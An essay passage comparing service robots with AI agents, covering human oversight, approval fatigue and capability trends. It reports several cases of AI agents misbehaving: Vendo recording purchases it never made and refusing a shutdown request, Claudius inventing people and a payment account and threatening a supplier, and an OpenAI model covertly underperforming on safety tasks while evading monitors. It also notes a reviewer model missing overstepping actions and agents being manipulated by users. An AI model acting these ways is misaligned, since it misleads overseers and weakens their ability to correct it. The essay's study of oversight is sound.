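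The table's figures hold only if every task passes review. If the developer has to redo one in five by hand, at eight hours each, a task with a 15-minute review takes 0.25 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.85 hours on average, and the daily total drops from 32 tasks to about four. With one-hour reviews it drops from eight to three. The failure rate matters more when reviews are quick, because redoing failures then takes up most of the developer's day. In practice, a developer would often send the task back to the agent instead, which takes another review but much less than eight hours.

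Frequent pauses add to people's workload. An agent that stops every ten steps will interrupt somebody five times on a 50-step task, and each time that person has to remember what the agent was doing. Drone operators handling several aircraft also lost track of what each one was doing, and their drones had to wait.

Delays matter less for most AI agents than for drones. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed projects could run in the background. Some processed requests in batches, hourly or overnight. A person can therefore let finished work accumulate and check it all at once, which the operator of a talking robot cannot do. The exceptions are agents that talk to people on the phone, because even a few seconds' pause is awkward.

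The remaining way to oversee more agents is to check only some of their work, as the teams that use a second model as a grader do. If an expert spends 10 minutes on one output in five, the average is 2 minutes per output, so the expert can cover 30 outputs an hour instead of six. This saves time only if the four outputs in five that no person reads are good enough to use.

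## Do AI agents know when to ask for help, and do people check them enough?

A company can leave part of an agent's work unread only if the agent reports trouble or somebody notices it in time. The agents that have run small shops and a café since 2025 can ask people for help when a broken tool or a missing ability stops them, but they rarely did so when they had forgotten or made up a fact. Staff or customers found most of the known mistakes. On one test of factual knowledge, leading models guess on 4% to 59% of the questions they can't answer correctly. As people get used to an agent, they approve more of its actions automatically, although experienced users also interrupt it more often than beginners do.

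### A shop with people as its hands

At the Henn na Hotel, machines served the guests and people dealt with whatever the machines couldn't do. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, software instead made the decisions and people stacked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, all Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack.

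Claudius could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs when the fridge needed restocking. As its instructions explained, Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free, yet the agent often acted without asking or checking. When an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

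Customers could easily persuade Claudius. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Someone would have had to keep repeating the correction.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that software cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where it learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know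 what caused the episode.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius. In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase. One of the most useful changes was a rule that it look up costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London.

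Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash granted about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

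The improvement may have happened partly because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, much as hotel guests lose interest in a robot. To get new testers, the company gave the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock.

### From a fridge to a shop and a café

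Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. In June, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better than the agent in the vending business (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He also said that agents do better the simpler the operation is, and the larger businesses support this.

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock and opening hours, and hired the staff. By September it had $60,000 left, and its sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to the SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. SFGate's reporter had to order a soft drink from Luna through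 a telephone on the counter instead of buying it from the clerk, and Luna at first mistook the brand name "Olipop" for "lollipop". The clerk could have sold the drink faster without Luna, just as the terminal in Sasebo could check guests in without the dinosaur.

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it handled day-to-day ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped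 out of the window, Mona no longer had access to it. Within about a month, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

Some of that was the cost of opening, and many new cafés lose money at first. But set-up costs were harder to blame by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Both businesses might do better with more customers, and a location or a product can fail under any manager. The losses are therefore weaker evidence about the agents than the individual mistakes are.

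### Who noticed the mistakes?

| Mistake | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius described a talk with an employee who did not exist | An Andon Labs employee | Nobody of that name worked there |
| Claudius gave a staff discount to nearly every customer | A customer | Nearly all the customers were staff |
| Claudius offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | An Anthropic employee | Claudius had no authority to hire |
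| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | The baristas | The staff had no way to cook them |
| Luna repeatedly took an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster | A shop clerk | The clerk could see the floor |
| Luna lost track of its own attendance policy | Andon Labs | A worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts |

The agent did not catch its own mistake in any of these cases. The list is biased because it leaves out most mistakes that agents corrected themselves and all those that nobody noticed. Still, it shows that people contributed knowledge of the place, the law or the staff that the agent never had or no longer had available.

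*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes an agent that makes dozens of decisions a day and turns to what it calls the Board when it meets a broken tool, a missing ability or a strategic uncertainty. In those cases Luna can tell that something is wrong, but it could not tell that it had forgotten the attendance policy. For months it gave an employee who kept arriving late warnings and extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

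Physical goods made some of Mona's mistakes hard to miss. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. Mistakes in an agent's records are harder to notice. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Anyone who had checked its notes earlier would have found nothing wrong. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but Vendo's false records hid its failure.

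Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a person. Petersson found the refusal slightly worrying. But Vendo had rightly rejected a forged letter that claimed official backing, and an agent that gave up control to anyone who asked would be easy to sabotage. An agent needs to know who may take over, and those people need a way to do so even if the agent refuses.

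### Do models admit that they don't know?

An agent that is unsure of a fact can look it up or ask somebody, but only if the model recognises that it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested whether models recognise this. Each model got 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, and could not search for answers. The instructions were to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A second model marked each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

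One question asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A model that replied that it couldn't be certain without checking a reliable source would count as not having attempted the question. A reply of 28.0 is wrong, but it has the same form and precision as the right answer, so a user who didn't already know the figure would find the error much harder to notice than a robot stuck in a corridor.

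Jackson and colleagues measure guessing with what they call the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in October 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November.

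A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the lowest rate in an earlier 2026 table from Artificial Analysis, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. About one in five of Opus's definite answers is therefore wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's. A company that checks every answer might prefer Opus, but one that checks few should prefer Carbon.

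Companies' own hallucination rates can look very different from those of Artificial Analysis, and the two are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on two and declines one is wrong on 2% of all questions, but its guessing rate on the Artificial Analysis measure is two-thirds.

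Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. If a test gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one, a guess with any chance of success is better than declining to answer. The firm's net score takes off a point for each wrong answer, so guessing helps only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Developers have made progress on this. In the 2025 paper, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The best now scores 54, on a version from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

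These rates don't measure how often agents make errors at work, because an agent can usually search the web or a company's files. But Claudius had a search tool and still made up a payment account. A model has to treat a fact as doubtful before it will look it up.

An agent can also do poor work for reasons other than ignorance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some research tasks without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. People can't rely on such an agent to ask for help, so someone has to compare its work with what it can normally do.

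### How people supervise agents

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

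The two trends suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see it going wrong. They may have learned where the agent tends to fail, as the professional dancers learned the habits of an unpredictable robot. On the most complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

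Other explanations are possible. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving experienced users who are unusually comfortable with it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt. And somebody who interrupts 9% of turns may still fail to interrupt the turns that need it.

Having people approve each step an agent takes is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a 2026 post about Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the tool's permission requests. It described this as approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. But users may have been right to accept that many if about 93% of the requests were harmless.

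Recent experiments give more direct evidence of overtrust. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. People with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the AI was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern. The puzzles were short and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a programmer whose own product could break.

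Another experiment suggests that relying on AI can make people worse at checking it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who lost skills through lack of practice, the developers with the assistant hadn't acquired them.

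### Calibrated trust or overtrust?

An approval rate cannot show whether people trust an agent too much, because it doesn't measure which requests they refuse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and two users each approve 93%. The first reads the requests and refuses 70, including 19 of the harmful ones. The second refuses 70 roughly at random and, on average, stops only one or two of the harmful ones.

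To tell the two apart, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests each user stops. It could slip harmless but clearly wrong requests into ordinary work and count how many each user refuses, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. The company would need to tell employees that it runs such tests, or it would be deceiving them.

The company could also check whether supervision varies with risk. A user with calibrated trust might let an agent edit a draft freely but read every command that deletes data. If users approve both equally fast, they are probably not reading. Finally, the company could follow the same users before and after they switch on automatic approval, and compare how many serious errors reach customers and how long each takes to find. This comparison would not leave out dissatisfied users, provided that the company also counted those who stopped using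 the agent.

A company can be right to require fewer approvals when an agent improves. If the rate of harmful requests falls from 20 in 1,000 to one in 1,000, a person who reads them all will spend most of the day approving harmless ones. People also pay less attention as problems become rare, as Bainbridge warned. A company with good reasons to cut approvals may therefore still need another way to catch the one harmful request.

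### Better ways to hand over

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), described much of the design problem before agents were common at work. It lists twelve challenges. Five concern what an agent must convey to its user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four, such as how much detail to give, affect all communication between them. The shops ran into several of these challenges.

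| What has to get across | How it went wrong in the shops |
|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Claudius promised to deliver goods in person |
| Whether the agent reached its goal | Vendo noted items as bought when it had not bought them |
| What the agent should do differently next time | Claudius brought back discounts within days of agreeing to end them |
| Which past events still matter | Luna lost track of its attendance policy |
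| How the user can verify what the agent did | Vendo's notes gave a false picture of its orders |

The list covers what a good handover must achieve, but there is less evidence on which designs achieve it. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a 2025 prototype, lets a user edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. It answered about 30% of a set of test questions correctly when working alone, and about 52% with help from a simulated user. That user was another language model that had extra information about the tasks and was always available. The test shows that an agent can make good use of help, but it didn't measure whether busy people would provide it.

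Anthropic's auto mode replaces many permission requests with a second model that reviews risky actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's own test, this reviewer missed about 17% of real cases of the agent overstepping. Auto mode is probably safer than a tired user who approves everything, and less safe than a careful user who reads each request. Seymour Cash's record suggests that such a reviewer needs a narrow task and clear rules. Cash had to weigh sales against discipline, whereas auto mode's reviewer only has to judge whether an action is allowed.

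Fixed rules have worked best in the shops. The procedure made Claudius look up every price, so it did not have to notice when it was uncertain. A person had to check each purchase, and Andon Labs employed Luna's staff itself so that no one's livelihood depended only on the agent's judgement. These rules work for foreseeable mistakes, but nobody had written one about onion futures.

For other decisions, the agent has to weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake. Let a right result be worth 1, a wrong one cost *k*, and a question to a person cost *h*, and assume that the person gets it right. If the agent's chance of being right alone is *q*, it should act without asking only when

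q > 1 − h / (1 + k)

Suppose asking for help uses up a tenth of the value of a right result. If a mistake only wastes the attempt (k = 0), the agent should act alone when it is more than 90% sure. If a mistake does harm equal to nine times that value (k = 9), the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99% sure. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore price a bag of crisps by itself but ask before signing a contract.

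The rule depends on a good estimate of *q*, which a model that guesses on half of the questions it can't answer does not have. Asking also has a greater downside when an agent does it too often, because people stop reading its questions and their answers become unreliable. A useful request includes what the agent intends to do, what it is unsure of and whether the action can be undone, so that the person can answer without reconstructing the task. Andon Labs' message to Luna was similar. It pointed the agent to the rule it had forgotten and asked a specific question, although the person had to start the conversation.

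## Which differences between robots and AI agents weaken the comparison?

The main reason to doubt that robots are a good guide to agents is that agents are improving quickly. If they learn to finish the work themselves, rules about when they should ask for help will matter less. The robots at the Henn na Hotel had no such prospect, because most of them were scripted machines. Other differences make the robots' record look more worrying for agents, because an agent's mistakes are harder to see and often harm people who don't know an agent was involved.

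### The case that robots are a poor guide

HIS gave its robot dinosaurs a receptionist's job that they couldn't do. One view is that the hotel's troubles therefore teach us about weak machines and reveal little about strong ones. The guide robot at the Japanese railway station is good evidence for this view, because most of its failures came from speech recognition, which has since improved greatly. Anyone who concluded in 2011 that a talking robot needs a human listener would probably be wrong today, even though nobody reorganised the station.

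Agents are also getting better at long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months.

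Even specialists have underestimated how fast AI agents are improving. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, the estimate for one new model was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

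Better models also reduce the human time a task takes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and were randomly assigned help from either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, but it measured hours of human work, which hardly any of the robot deployments did.

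AI now speeds up the research that improves it. After eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that nothing obvious would stop it from increasing over the next year.

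Depending on the method, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it is 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's explanations for the lower 1.4 figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

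Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, less than a year away. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that nobody has yet given a reason why AI couldn't do any particular human task, including managing other AIs, and that a developer can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train on the recordings. If that is right, other agents will eventually do whatever work one agent leaves over, and none will remain for people.

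### The case that the problems belong to organisations

The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean that AI will matter little. In the law journal Jotwell's summary, they distinguish invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a legal research tool built on the model, and diffusion, when law firms widely adopt the tool. Faster invention need not speed up diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the models' abilities do.

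In the hospital that Mutlu and Forlizzi studied, some wards welcomed the same delivery robot that others resented. The organisation remains accountable however good the machine is. Commonwealth Bank had to apologise after misjudging what its voice bot had saved, and even with a better bot, someone would still have had to decide how many jobs to cut.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots to factories, writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread. Copies cost nothing, but businesses wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change what they do. Development of Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware spreads more slowly. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987,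 and Waymo's fleet is still tiny beside the number of cars in San Francisco.

A reader asked Brooks whether such cycles were getting shorter. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had made. This is a weak reply, because a pattern in past technologies doesn't show that future ones must follow it. But *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) calls this a golden age for deploying robots, thanks to cheap parts from phones and electric scooters.

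Spending on AI has grown much faster than his rule suggests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year when he wrote in 2026. Linux had to replace systems that businesses already ran on, whereas an agent can often use a firm's existing programs. But buying an agent is only the start of adoption, and most executives surveyed early this year saw no effect of AI on productivity.

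The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says that the framework holds barring a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that one could be coming. Narayanan adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether gains on tasks with clear answers will extend to the rest of a job.

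So far, AI's gains on verifiable tasks extend only partly to messier work. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths derived from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the derived lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. Real work depends on other people and on things a newcomer would not know, while METR's tasks are designed to need little such context.

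AI agents are improving too fast for us to assume they will repeat the failures of 2015 robots. But they have improved least at most of the work that machines leave to people, so people will probably still have to do some of it for a while.

### The differences one at a time

In the table, "weaker" means the problem is smaller for agents than for robots, "stronger" means it is larger, and "different" means it takes another form.

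| Difference | Human labour | Exceptions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act digitally | Weaker | Weaker | Different |
| Copies cost almost nothing | Weaker | Stronger | Different |
| Agents work fast | Different | Weaker | Stronger |
| Errors are hard to see | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Some actions can be undone | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Agents do many kinds of task | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
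| Hostile users can be anywhere | Stronger | Stronger | Different |
| Outsiders suffer many errors | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

Much of the work that robots made for people was physical, such as fetching Hug from its parking place or clearing snow from a delivery robot. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites a report that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a car door that a passenger left open. AI agents don't need this physical help, although people still have to write their instructions and test them. Agents also have no face that could mislead users, only fluent language.

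HIS had to buy a doll for every room and then remove them all, whereas one correction can reach every copy of an agent, so fixing a fault doesn't take more work when more copies are in use. But identical copies also fail together. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Waiting cars blocked junctions. The fan-out formula would have badly underestimated the staff needed that day because so many cars asked at once. An update can also change where an agent fails, so what its users have learned about it goes out of date.

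One difference is speed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A failed attempt therefore wastes little time if a test can detect it automatically, because the agent can try again. If a person has to read the result, unreviewed work piles up and people are tempted to approve it unread. In practice, agents' runs have been short. Anthropic, as quoted by Ftrain, reported that 99.9% of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, at a time when METR rated a Claude model as capable of tasks of nearly five hours. The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR's figure is the time a person would take.

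**Visibility of errors.** Anyone can spot a stuck robot, but just finding an agent's mistakes can take skilled work. Even automated tests of code miss a lot. emptysqua.re describes a METR study of code changes that had passed such tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes, for example because they broke unrelated code or didn't really fix the bug.

Some of an AI agent's actions are easier to undo than a robot's. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds, but a nurse can't undo a resident's fall. Other agent actions are harder to reverse. Nobody can reliably recall an email or a leaked password, and a payment may be hard to get back. Companies can reduce this risk by having the agent write drafts for a person to send. Most mistakes then waste only the attempt, so people can safely give the agent more freedom while it is drafting.

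AI agents can do a wider range of tasks than service robots. A cloakroom arm can't take over when the robot receptionist fails, but a capable agent may be able to finish work that another agent couldn't. However, users have trouble learning what a machine can do when it does many things. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence of success on another of the same length. This is less of a problem for a company that gives its agent one task over and over, since it can find out which group the task belongs to.

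Hostile users can reach an AI agent more easily than a robot. A child who wanted to kick the robot in the Japanese mall had to be there, and could kick only one robot at a time. Someone who wants to cheat an agent can try from anywhere, as often as they like, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. The reporters who talked Claudius into giving away its stock were testing it, but a thief could have used similar arguments. People who run agents must decide whom the agent should trust, as well as how far to trust the agent, which is the main question with robots.

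People harmed by an AI agent's mistake may not know that the agent caused it. The hotel guest whose snoring set off the robot Churi knew what had woken him and could complain at once. A patient whose treatment is late because an agent got an insurance form wrong may blame the insurer or the doctor. The organisation then learns of the mistake late or not at all, and the patient has to chase it up. The employee who approved the form loses nothing, so experience won't necessarily teach them to check more carefully. Service robots have also harmed people outside the organisations that used them, but usually someone nearby could see the machine that did it.

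### What would show that better machines dissolve the robot lessons?

A falling exception rate isn't enough, because companies give better agents more to do. The break-even calculation for delivery robots multiplied the exception rate *e* by the minutes per exception *r* and added the upkeep *c*. For *N* tasks, the total human work is

N × (e × r + c)

If *r* stays the same, the time spent on exceptions falls only when *e* falls by a larger factor than *N* grows. Otherwise each person gets more done, but the organisation still needs at least as many people to handle exceptions.

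METR's trend allows a rough estimate. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. A simple curve of this kind gives a failure rate of

e = t / (t + h)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the agent's time horizon. With a horizon of 40 hours, an agent would fail on 2.4% of one-hour tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and the failure rate on the same tasks will fall to about 0.25%. Suppose the number of tasks grows eightfold in that year, in line with the revenue growth that Todd calculated. Total exceptions would then fall by nearly a fifth, so on these assumptions capability would just outrun growth.

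The result depends heavily on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The simple version assumes that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. If it reached 80% only on tasks an eighth as long as its horizon, the same progress would cut failures on one-hour tasks from 7.9% to 1.8%, and total exceptions would nearly double. Revenue is also a crude measure of the number of tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

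Measurements of very high reliability would help, but METR does not report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because it would need many more tasks and very short ones. In a paper, Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Companies could supply better evidence from their own records by following the same kinds of task over time and counting everyone who works on them, including contractors, as well as the errors that customers find later. The errors matter because a company can lower its exception rate by having the machine request help less often. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation requests to suit its larger fleet and giving cars information about power cuts so that they could drive more decisively. Brooks regards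 this as removing a safety feature because there weren't enough people to support it. Waymo may well be right that the cars no longer need to ask, and the accident record at dark signals would show whether it is.

The lesson about workplaces needs a different test of whether the same agent saves similar amounts of time in very different organisations. METR's pilot gave people different models for the same task, whereas a company could give one model to randomly chosen teams across several departments. If the savings varied as much as nurses' opinions of the delivery robot did, managers would still have to study each department before deploying an agent there. The robot hotel planned near Shenzhen will allow another kind of comparison when it opens in 2027, because it will use far better machines for much the same jobs as in Sasebo.
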